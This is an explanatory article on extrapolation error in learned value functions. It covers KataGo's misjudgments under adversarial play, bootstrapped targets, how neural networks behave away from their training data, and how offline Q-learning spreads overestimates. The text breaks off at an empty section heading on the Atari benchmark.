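# Extrapolation error in learned value functions: states missing from the training data and the positions game engines misjudge

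## Value functions, training data and game engines: the basic concepts

A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation. In a board game, the natural measure is the chance of winning, which modern game programs estimate with a neural network trained on many past games. The estimates are usually very good. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, in large part because its estimates are so accurate. But in some positions, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% when it has already lost and an amateur could see the problem.

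Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such positions by training a second program only to beat KataGo. In the games this program won, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before it lost a large group of stones. The team's Go expert reviewed one of these games and judged that a human would easily have seen the trap, and that someone with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. This is one expert's opinion of one game, but it is consistent with another result, in which a Go novice on the team beat the attacking program.

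One plausible explanation is that KataGo's training games included almost no positions like these, so its estimate for them was a guess that had never been checked against the result of a game. Evaluating this explanation requires some terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings reward. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. In Go, the state is the board position, whose turn it is and any history the rules require. An action is a legal move, and the only reward comes at the end of the game. A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

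The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example of discounting with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A game that is certain to end needs no discounting, so γ can be 1 and the return is the result of the game.

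The value function V(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy π. A second value function, Q(s,a), usually called the Q-function, is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whether or not π would choose it, and then follows π. An agent with a Q-function can choose a move by comparing one number per action, while an agent with only V also has to know which state each action leads to. In Go, the rules provide this information.

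Both functions depend on the policy as well as the state, so a winning endgame has a low value for a player who will misplay it.

The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can come after it, and the Bellman equation expresses this. In the form that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use, it has two halves:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

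V(s) = E[Q(s,a)]

E stands for an average, in the first line over the states that might follow and in the second over the actions that π might choose. For the best possible policy, a maximum takes the place of the second average:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[max Q(s′,a′)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′.

A corridor of three cells, adapted from an example in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the equation. The cells are A, B and C from top to bottom, and the agent can move up or down. Leaving at the bottom earns a reward of 1, and leaving at the top ends the walk with no reward. With γ = 0.9, moving down from C is worth 1. Moving down from B earns no immediate reward but leads to C, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and moving down from A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

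### Bootstrapped targets and observed outcomes

An agent that starts without these numbers has to estimate them from experience, and the difficulty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, is that "value is not directly observed". A learning algorithm therefore needs a stand-in, the training target, and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (target − old estimate)

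where η is the learning rate. There are two basic choices of target. A bootstrapped target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, r + γV(s′). It contains another value estimate, and training on such a target is what the field calls bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait until the episode is over and use the return that the agent actually obtained. In a game that return is the final result, written z, and the name for it here is the outcome target.

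Suppose the current estimates in the corridor are 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, with η = 0.5. The agent moves down from B to C and receives nothing. The bootstrapped target for B is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the estimate for B falls from 0.4 to 0.29. The true value of B is 0.9, so the estimate got worse even though the agent made the right move, because the estimate for C was too low.

With an outcome target, the algorithm does not update yet. The agent moves down again, out of C, and receives its reward of 1. The return from B is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the estimate for B rises from 0.4 to 0.65.

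Ordinary training corrects the bootstrapped error. The agent keeps passing through C, so the estimate for C climbs towards 1, and the estimate for B follows. But if the data never include a step out of C, the estimate for C is whatever the network happens to produce. If that number is 3, the target for B is 2.7, even though no return in this corridor can exceed 1.

Outcome targets also have two drawbacks. First, they are noisy. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, a position from which the player wins six games in ten has a value of 0.6, but each game supplies a target of either 1 or 0, so the network has to average over many games to reach 0.6. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the method as often much less efficient for this reason, although it avoids the divergent estimates to which bootstrapping with neural networks is prone. Some methods compromise by counting several real rewards before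 falling back on an estimate. The second drawback, which matters more for Go, is that outcomes depend on how the players play. If both sides misplay a certain kind of position in the same way, z will record the wrong winner game after game, and a network trained on z will learn to predict that winner.

### Where the data come from

An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that is collecting the data, while an off-policy method can learn about one policy from data that another collected. Q-learning is the standard off-policy method. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it learns values for the best policy, independently of the behaviour that the agent follows. Its target is r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), which uses the action with the highest estimate in s′ even if the agent did something else there. SARSA, a closely related on-policy method, uses the action that the agent took.

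Most off-policy methods continue to collect data while they learn, partly by using the newest policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must learn the best policy it can from a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where hospitals have records of past treatments but a partly trained policy could not be allowed to experiment on patients. If an agent overrates an action and can still collect data, it will try the action, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so its estimate stays too high.

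How accurately a policy can be evaluated from a dataset depends on coverage, the extent to which the dataset contains the states and actions that following the policy would produce. A log of corridor walks in which the agent only ever moved down fully covers the policy "always move down", but it has no information about moving up from B, however many walks it contains. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) conclude more generally, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, that a given dataset permits accurate evaluation of only some policies. If a dataset has no examples relevant to a policy, reweighting the examples it does have will not help.

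It is hard to say how much coverage is enough. For problems small enough to store one number per state and action in a table, there is a classical answer for methods that keep collecting data. SARSA, one such method, converges on the best values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For offline learning, Levine and colleagues knew in 2020 of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy, and they called even the formal definition of adequate coverage an open problem. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, and any collection of games contains only a tiny fraction of them. A Go network therefore nearly always estimates the value of a position it has never seen, and it mostly does so well. For Go, "covered" has to mean that the data contain something similar enough, which is much harder to determine than whether an exact position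 is in a table.

### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and exploitability

So far the agent has faced a fixed environment. In Go it faces an opponent, who may look for positions where the agent's estimates are bad.

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The minimax value is the best result a player can guarantee against a perfect opponent. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the minimax value against any opponent. Wang and colleagues define the exploitability of a strategy as how much more than the minimax value a best-responding opponent obtains against it.

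Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of exploitability. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. No other reply does better, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

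Go is far too large for anyone to compute a strategy's exploitability exactly, but the win rate of any opponent who beats it gives a lower bound. If two players alternate colours, the value of the match is a 50% win rate by symmetry, so a player who loses 97% of the games has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. Wang and colleagues trained a program that won at about that rate against KataGo at a setting well beyond human strength. A strategy can therefore beat every human and still be very far from an equilibrium, because strength against the usual opponents doesn't guarantee security against the worst one.

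*Reinforcement Learning* lists as a limitation that an equilibrium in a sequential game does not specify how to play in situations the equilibrium strategies never reach. This limitation is smaller in zero-sum games. A strategy that secures the minimax value must do so against every opponent, including one who plays bizarre moves, so it needs adequate replies in every position the opponent can reach by changing only its own moves. It can neglect only positions that arise if it departs from its own prescribed moves. The opponent that beat KataGo placed stones and passed like any other player, so an equilibrium strategy would have had to cope with it, either by defending in time or by never getting into the kind of position in which KataGo lost.

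### An AlphaZero-style engine

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go without human games. One neural network takes in the position and has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the engine runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows lines of play that the policy head rates as promising, applies the value head to the positions it reaches, and averages those estimates back up the tree to compare the candidate moves. Each simulated line counts as one visit, and more visits generally mean stronger play. The training data come from self-play, in which the engine plays against itself. Training adjusts the policy head towards the moves the search ranked highest, and the value head towards the result of the game. *Even Superhuman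 Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as a feedback loop in which a better network improves the search and a better search gives the network better examples to learn from.

Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, which Wang and colleagues mention as a reason why one might have expected a self-taught engine to be hard to exploit. But a real engine plays a finite number of games, and its own choice of moves determines which positions come up. If neither side ever steers towards a certain kind of position, the value head gets no results from it to train on. An engine can therefore play a huge number of games against itself and still have poor coverage of the positions an unfamiliar opponent might bring about.

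### What "extrapolation error" originally meant

Game engines' errors on unfamiliar positions resemble a failure in offline learning that Fujimoto and colleagues named "extrapolation error". They used the term specifically for the unrealistic values that an agent learning a Q-function from a fixed dataset assigns to unseen pairs of state and action. The error enters through the bootstrapped target. At the next state s′, the policy selects an action a′ that the dataset does not contain, and the unchecked estimate Q(s′,a′) becomes part of what the network learns from.

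Hardly any of this applies to KataGo. Its value head takes only a position as input, not an action, and is trained to predict the results of finished games, and its set of training games keeps growing. The two cases share the missing data, so applying the term "extrapolation error" to unseen Go positions amounts to claiming that missing data causes the errors.

Some initial support exists for the claim that engines misjudge certain positions because their training data lacked them. The positions involve a group of stones that loops round and connects to itself. David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that Go programs struggle to judge such groups and that the groups are normally very rare. But rarity alone does not establish the cause, because a network might also have a structural difficulty with rings that would persist however many it saw in training. Adding the missing positions to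 the training games would help distinguish the two explanations, since the misjudgment should disappear if absent data were the whole problem.

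## What a neural network outputs where it has no data

A neural network produces an output for any input of the right format. Given a board position unlike any in its training games, a value head performs the same arithmetic as it does on a familiar one and returns the same kind of number, but that number was never compared with a target during training. The training loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds up only the errors on the training examples. Two networks with the same outputs on those examples therefore have the same loss, however much their outputs differ elsewhere.

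### Many functions fit the same data

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with the sine function in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. One polynomial stays within about 1% of sin(x) between −π and π but diverges further out, while the sine keeps oscillating. They trained a network on that interval and tested it from π to 3π. Its average error was 0.3% inside the interval and 155.9% outside. An otherwise identical network given sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Those inputs already encoded the fact that the function repeats, which data from a single period can't establish.

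Testing on held-out data doesn't help if those data come from the same interval. Suppose two candidate functions differ by an average of ε over the training region, and the n training targets carry random noise of size σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for at least one of the two candidates, any test on these data picks correctly with a probability of at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 54%, barely better than a coin toss. More data normally raises the limit. But if the two functions agree exactly on the training region, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% for any amount of data.

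### An example with two features

The network's output away from the data is still not random, because something has to determine which of the many functions that fit the data is produced by training. The very small example that follows illustrates what does this, though it is not KataGo's real computation.

Imagine a rule that predicts a score from two features of a position, x₁ and x₂:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

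In every training position, the two features x₁ and x₂ have the same value, from 1 to 10, and that value is the correct score. The rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ therefore fits perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. For a new position with x₁ = 8, x₂ = 1 and a correct score of 1, the prediction is 8w₁ + (1 − w₁) = 1 + 7w₁. Weights that fit the training data can give any prediction from 1 to 8 if neither is negative, and any number if negative weights are allowed.

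Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's feature. Here the features are always equal, so both weights always change by the same amount. If they start at zero they stay equal, and they stop at 0.5 each. The prediction for the new position is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Other training choices lead to other answers, all with zero training error:

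| Training choice | Effective weights | Prediction for (8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Gradient descent from (0.6, 0) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), with x₂ multiplied by 3 before it enters | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Fit w₁ alone first, then w₂ | 1 and 0 | 8 |
| Fit w₂ alone first, then w₁ | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The first two rows follow a general result in *Deep learning* (2021). If gradient descent converges on a linear model with squared error, it reaches the solution closest to its starting point among those that fit the data. The last two rows use coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time and, according to *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), may reach a different solution from gradient descent.

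Adding a million more training positions with equal features would not change the table, but one position with features 3 and 2 and a correct score of 2 would leave (0, 1) as the only pair of weights that fits.

Large networks have no such simple formula, but they too can agree on familiar inputs and differ on others. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes an experiment that moved through the space of possible weights from one trained network to three others, all with an accuracy of at least 0.99 on the usual inputs, which were pulses of a fixed size. When the pulses became weaker, two of the three new networks lost accuracy before the original did. When the pulses became stronger, only one network lost accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this situation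 "underspecification" and argues that a training procedure sensitive only to performance on familiar data chooses arbitrarily among the networks that do well there.

### Inputs far from all the data

Researchers often study extrapolation by moving the input steadily away from the training data and recording the output. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the kinks stop almost as soon as the input leaves the training range, so the output becomes nearly straight along any line away from the origin. Straight-line fits to their networks' predictions had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their proof covers only infinitely wide networks with two layers, but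 the pattern held in experiments with other depths, widths and learning rates. The networks therefore failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, though they did extend linear functions if the training data covered all directions.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, repeated this kind of test with three types of unit, training small networks on x² between −3 and 3. Past x = 3, the ReLU network roughly kept the slope it had at the edge, following the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of the correct 36. The network of sigmoid units, which have bounded outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, common in today's transformers, are a smooth relative of ReLU, and the outputs of 14 of 15 GELU networks grew without limit in both directions. One of them returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where x² is 40,000.

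Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, can remove this growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded at any distance from the data, though the output can still be wrong. Their experiments on small networks agreed with this result. They also prove that, even with layer normalisation, some weights that minimise the training loss produce arbitrarily large outputs, so the bound depends on which loss-minimising weights gradient descent reaches.

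Extrapolation sometimes works. A ReLU network can extend the function |x| almost perfectly because |x|, like the network's output, is made of straight pieces. *Into the danger zone* (2026) cites a growing body of work in scientific machine learning in which networks generalise much further than pessimistic theory implies.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier assign a probability arbitrarily close to 1 to some class. As the input is scaled up, each class's score eventually grows in a straight line, so the gap between the highest score and the rest grows too, and the usual conversion from scores to probabilities turns a wide gap into near-certainty. They also scaled up images of random noise until a network was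 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs.

This theorem doesn't apply directly to Go. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and a Go position can't be scaled up that way. Their networks were also less overconfident on unscaled inputs. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on its own test photographs, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on noise. The digit network's average confidence on noise was only 46%.

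### Reversion to a constant

That drop in confidence on unfamiliar images fits a finding by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) that seems at first to contradict Hein and colleagues. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they report that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often converge on one constant. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input, which is the average of the training targets if training minimises squared error.

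"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports tests of image and text networks on eight datasets with three loss functions. It measures how unfamiliar a test set is by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set, with a score of 0.5 if the classifier never can and 1 if it always can. As the score rose, the networks' predictions generally came closer to the best constant guess, the single output that would minimize the average training loss if the network ignored its input. Inside the networks, unfamiliar inputs produced signals that matched the weights poorly and shrank from layer to layer. This left the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input, and the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant guess.

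Whether this behaviour is safe depends on the average target. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, a network predicted the rewards for naming an image's class and for declining to answer. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −4, and declining 0. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is −3.5, so declining has the highest average. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network's predictions increasingly favoured declining. An ordinary classifier, for which declining was never the right answer in training, almost never declined.

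Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between reversion to a constant and unlimited growth to the type of network. They expect growth in networks with few inputs, no normalisation and unbounded outputs, and reversion in networks with many inputs, where normalisation or a conversion to probabilities limits the output. But normalisation can't be essential to reversion, because Kang and colleagues saw similar internal patterns in networks with and without it. Rocha and colleagues add that reversion may be the more dangerous error, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurd one.

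If a value head trained on wins (1) and losses (0) reverted to the average result, it would output about 0.5, assuming the player to move wins half the time. KataGo's estimate of over 99% in lost positions is far from that. Kang and colleagues did not study value functions and left Q-learning for future work, so it is unclear how far, if at all, their finding applies to game engines. But if missing data explain KataGo's error, they must cause it in some way other than making the network revert to an average.

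### Distant inputs and broken correlations

The two-feature example suggests what that way might be. After gradient descent from zero, both weights are 0.5, and the rule behaves quite differently on three inputs that are all absent from training:

- For (300, 300), the prediction is 300. The input is far away but lies in the direction in which the training data varied, and the rule extends its straight line.
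- For (300, −300), the prediction is 0, which is also what this rule outputs with no input at all. The two features cancel, much as poorly matched signals fade in the networks that Kang and colleagues examined.
- For (8, 1), the prediction is 4.5. Both values are common in training, the number is unremarkable, and it is wrong.

Each feature of the last input looks ordinary on its own, but the combination is new. In training, x₁ and x₂ always agreed, so a rule could rely on either. In the new position they disagree, so they are no longer interchangeable. The features still produce a strong signal, so nothing pushes the output towards an average value.

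Xu and colleagues describe such correlations as missing combinations of features, and give the example of images in which camels appear only in deserts. A linear rule needs only enough variety in the data to separate its features. A ReLU network can represent many more functions, so it needs stricter coverage before the data determine even a linear target.

Two of the exceptions that Kang and colleagues report look like broken correlations, or at least fit this account. One was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The other was a set of digit images altered to mislead the classifier. These images were less like the training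 data than the originals, yet they produced stronger internal signals and predictions further from the constant.

There is no sharp boundary between inputs that are far from the training data and inputs that break its correlations. A simple check on whether x₁ equals x₂ would flag (8, 1), so a statistician could reasonably call both kinds out of distribution. Nearly every new Go position combines features in a way the training games did not, usually without causing a misjudgment. To attribute a misjudgment to a broken correlation, one must identify which features occurred together in the training data and show that the estimate relies on the wrong one.

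### What "confident but arbitrary" means for a value estimate

A value estimate of 99% is a prediction of an almost certain win, but it doesn't measure how much evidence the network has for that prediction. For positions similar to those in the training games, one can check the estimate by counting how often players with that estimate go on to win. Good calibration on those positions doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for positions unlike any in the training games.

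An estimate is "arbitrary" if the training data would have permitted a different number. Such an estimate isn't random, since a given network returns the same estimate for the same position every time. It can still be correct, as with the rule in the table that predicts the correct score of 1.

Retraining may not expose the error either. Every run of gradient descent from zero weights predicts 4.5, so ten runs would all give the same wrong answer. Real networks start from random weights, so their predictions vary more, but Rocha and colleagues found a similar problem on a synthetic wave pattern. Given the correct rule, the training data determined the answer at 56.3% of the distant test points, yet ensembles of separately trained networks were confidently wrong there.

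A network can be confidently wrong in positions missing from its training data, but the missing data don't determine the size or direction of the error. Explaining why KataGo's estimates err towards 99% also requires knowing what the network computes in those positions. For example, it might apply a local rule that works for ordinary groups of stones but fails for rings.

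## How Q-learning on a fixed dataset spreads errors from unseen actions

Bootstrapped targets can cause a wrong estimate for an action missing from the dataset to distort the estimates for actions in it. Without bootstrapping, a network's wrong output for an unfamiliar input need not affect its other outputs.

### Where the unseen action enters

An offline dataset is a list of records, each with a state s, the action a that some agent took there, the reward r and the next state s′. For each record, Q-learning moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′,a′). The values of r and s′ come from the record, but the algorithm chooses a′ as the action with the highest estimated value in s′, even if the dataset has no example of that action in that state.

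In a simple example, an agent moves through three states, s1, s2 and s3, and then the episode ends. In every logged episode, the agent goes forward three times and receives a reward of 1 on the last step. With γ = 0.9, going forward is worth 0.81 in s1, 0.9 in s2 and 1 in s3. At s3 the agent can also quit, which ends the episode with no reward. No logged episode includes quitting, and the network happens to estimate its value at 3.

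| State | Action | In the data? | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | forward | yes | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| s2 | forward | yes | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| s3 | forward | yes | 1 | 1 |
| s3 | quit | no | 0 | 3 |

Going forward from s3 ends the episode, so its target is the reward, and the network learns the correct value of 1. The target for s2 is 0.9 × max(1, 3) = 2.7, and the target for s1 is 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, goes forward twice and then quits, earning nothing.

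The training loss does not reveal the error, because all three logged estimates match their targets exactly and the loss is zero. A smaller error would be even harder to notice. If the network estimated the value of quitting at 1.05, the estimates for s1 and s2 would be only 5% too high, but the policy would still quit. An underestimate would do no harm here, since an estimate of −3 would leave the maximum at 1.

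When actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints, an algorithm can't compare them all. Instead, a second network, the actor, learns to output actions with high Q-values, and the algorithm uses its output as a′. According to *SMAC* (2026), a paper on offline learning, overestimating an unseen action both raises the target and pushes the actor further towards that action.

### Three causes of extrapolation error

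Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions that the current policy would produce. They distinguish three causes. The simplest is absent data, where the dataset has nothing similar to the pair (s′,a′), as in the chain.

Model bias arises when chance affects which state follows an action. Q-learning averages over the next states in the dataset, whose frequencies may differ from their true probabilities. If an action succeeds half the time but all three recorded attempts succeeded, the algorithm learns its value as if it always succeeded.

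Training mismatch can occur even when the dataset has enough examples. The loss weights each state-action pair by how often it appears in the data, not by how often the current policy would choose it. If the policy comes to prefer an action that appears in only 100 of a million records (0.01%), the network can fit that action badly while barely raising the loss. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) likewise extends its argument about unseen actions to rarely seen ones, because networks trained by gradient descent typically struggle to fit under-represented data.

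### How the error passes from state to state

For problems small enough to store in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derive the error exactly. They define a second environment whose transition probabilities, p_B, are the frequencies in the dataset rather than the true probabilities, p_M. In this environment, taking an action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the value the table held for that action before training. Q-learning on the dataset converges to the optimal values for this second environment.

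The extrapolation error for a policy π is its true value minus its value in the dataset's environment:

ε(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q_B(s,a)

An overestimate therefore has a negative ε. The error satisfies an equation much like the Bellman equation, with sums over the next states s′ and next actions a′:

ε(s,a) = Σ [p_M(s′|s,a) − p_B(s′|s,a)] · [r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q_B(s′,a′)]
  + γ Σ p_M(s′|s,a) Σ π(a′|s′) ε(s′,a′)

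The first line is the error that arises at this step. Its first bracket is the difference between the true probability of reaching s′ and the frequency of that transition in the data, and its second bracket is the value of going there according to the dataset's environment. If the frequencies match the true probabilities, this line is zero. The second line is the error carried back from later steps. It averages the errors of the next state-action pairs, weighted by how likely the real environment and the policy are to lead to them, and multiplies the result by γ.

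In the chain, let π be the greedy policy. The true reward for quitting at s3 is 0, but in the dataset's environment it is 3, so the first line gives 0 − 3 = −3. The second line adds nothing because no steps follow. The data are correct for going forward at s2, so the first line is zero and the second gives 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7. At s1 the error is −2.43. These errors are larger than the differences in the table because the table's true values are for an agent that keeps going forward. The greedy policy gets no reward from any of the three states, so its entire estimated value is error.

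In a deterministic environment, one record of a transition is enough to give its exact probability. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in this case the dataset gives a policy's exact value, whatever the rewards are, if and only if the policy visits only recorded state-action pairs. In a stochastic environment, exact values may require infinitely many records.

Errors can also accumulate over long tasks. If every step adds the same new error e, the total approaches e/(1 − γ), which is 10e for γ = 0.9 and 100e for γ = 0.99. The error e can itself grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), because it is proportional to the value of the states that follow. *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) accordingly cites a bound on extrapolation error that scales with 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this bound 100 times looser, though the actual error may be far below it.

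### Why the errors tend upwards

An estimate for an unseen action can be too low as easily as too high, but the target takes the maximum, which tends to select the high ones. Suppose five actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, but the largest of the five averages 1.16. With ten actions, the largest averages 1.54. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) attributes this overestimation bias to Q-learning's use of the highest estimate to approximate the highest expected value.

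In the chain, suppose the network correctly values going forward from s3 at 1, but s3 also has five unseen, worthless actions whose estimates have errors of this kind. The chance that at least one of them is estimated above 1 is about 58%, or about 82% with ten such actions. The greedy policy would then usually take a worthless action, even though each estimate is unbiased.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for errors spread evenly between −e and e. If n actions are equally good, a single update overestimates by an average of

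γ · e · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

which is 0.6e for five actions and γ = 0.9. Under worst-case assumptions, an agent with five actions and a 60-step path to a reward of 1 should be expected to fail unless e is below about 0.0094. In their experiments with a simulated robot, one type of network often learned values that exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

The bias disappears if one action is so much better than the rest that errors can't change which one ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little overestimation in games, where few moves are usually good. But this holds only if the errors are small compared with the differences in value between moves, and the error for an unseen move may be larger.

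Overestimation bias can occur even when no data are missing. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes a simulation that added zero-mean noise to the estimates used in the targets. Q-learning converged faster than SARSA, but to values above the optimal ones. Fixed datasets make the problem worse because the action whose value is most overestimated may also be one that the data don't cover, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains.

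### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm that uses an actor to choose continuous actions. In each experiment, one agent produced the data, and a second agent, starting from random weights, learned from that data without acting itself.

They made the data in three ways:

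- **Final buffer:** The first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, to provide broad coverage. The second agent then trained on the complete record.
- **Concurrent:** Both agents trained at the same time on the same growing record, but only the first one acted.
- **Imitation:** A fully trained agent acted as an expert and recorded a million steps for the second agent to learn from.

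The second agent did significantly worse than the first in all three experiments. To check its value estimates, the researchers ran the agent's current policy from 100 recorded state-action pairs and measured the returns. With the final buffer, the estimates were highly unstable despite the variety of the data. With the expert's data, the agent quickly adopted actions the expert would not have taken, its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Expert data provide good examples to copy but little evidence that other actions are worse.

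The concurrent result is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the second agent did much worse in all five runs. Its value estimates diverged, while the first agent's remained stable. Later "tandem" experiments studied this pairing of an active and a passive learner.

Learning from a fixed dataset can work. DDPG learned two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random actions. These tasks have so few dimensions that random actions covered them well enough.

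### How new data correct an overestimate

The first agent in the concurrent experiment could try the actions it overrated and record the results. The second agent started from different weights, so it overrated different actions, which the first agent had no particular reason to try.

In the chain, an agent that can act will quit at s3, because the estimate for quitting is 3 and the estimate for going forward is 1. It receives no reward, so the target for quitting is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for quitting falls to 1.5 after one attempt and 0.75 after two, which is below the value of going forward. The agent then goes forward again, the target for s2 falls back to 0.9, and the estimate for s1 then falls too. An offline agent keeps training on the same three logged steps, and none of them provides a target for quitting.

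An overestimate can be useful to an agent that collects data, since it encourages the agent to try actions whose value is uncertain. Off-policy methods benefit too. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that in ordinary off-policy training, the policy that collects the data lags behind the learned policy, so it eventually tests the learned policy's mistakes.

This correction is limited because an agent has no reason to try an action it underrates. It will discover the mistake only through random exploration or by generalising from other actions. The agent also can't test actions in states it never reaches.

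### How estimates can grow without limit

The chain explains why estimates are too high but not why they diverge, since its errors shrink by 10% with each step back. It assumed that the estimate for quitting stays at 3, but in a real network, changing one estimate also changes others. Gulcehre and colleagues describe a vicious loop in which an overestimated action raises the values of nearby state-action pairs, and the network's smoothness then raises the estimate for that action further.

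Even a network with a single weight w can produce this loop. Let its estimate for a logged action be w and its estimate for the unseen action in the next state be 2w. With no reward and γ = 0.9, the target for the logged action is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If w is positive, the target is always higher than the estimate, so each update raises the estimate and raises the target by even more. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and is about 2,200 times larger after 100 updates. If the unseen action's estimate were w instead of 2w, the target would be 0.9w and the estimate would shrink towards zero.

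Whether estimates diverge therefore depends on how strongly an update to the logged actions also changes the estimates inside the targets. *AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for Adam, a widely used training algorithm. It describes the effect of one update on the errors as a matrix, and the errors die out if and only if every eigenvalue of that matrix is below 1 in absolute value. The proof applies to a simplified late stage of training, in which the greedy actions and the network's response to updates no longer change. Ordinary supervised learning has fixed targets, so it lacks this feedback, which helps explain why such collapses are much rarer there.

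Qiao and colleagues compared their condition with the behaviour of TD3+BC, an offline method that keeps its policy close to the logged actions. The condition held and training remained stable on a simulated walking task, but on a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, the condition failed, the value estimates diverged and performance fell sharply. As of 2026, value estimates can still diverge even in some methods designed to limit the use of unseen actions.

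### The Atari benchmark

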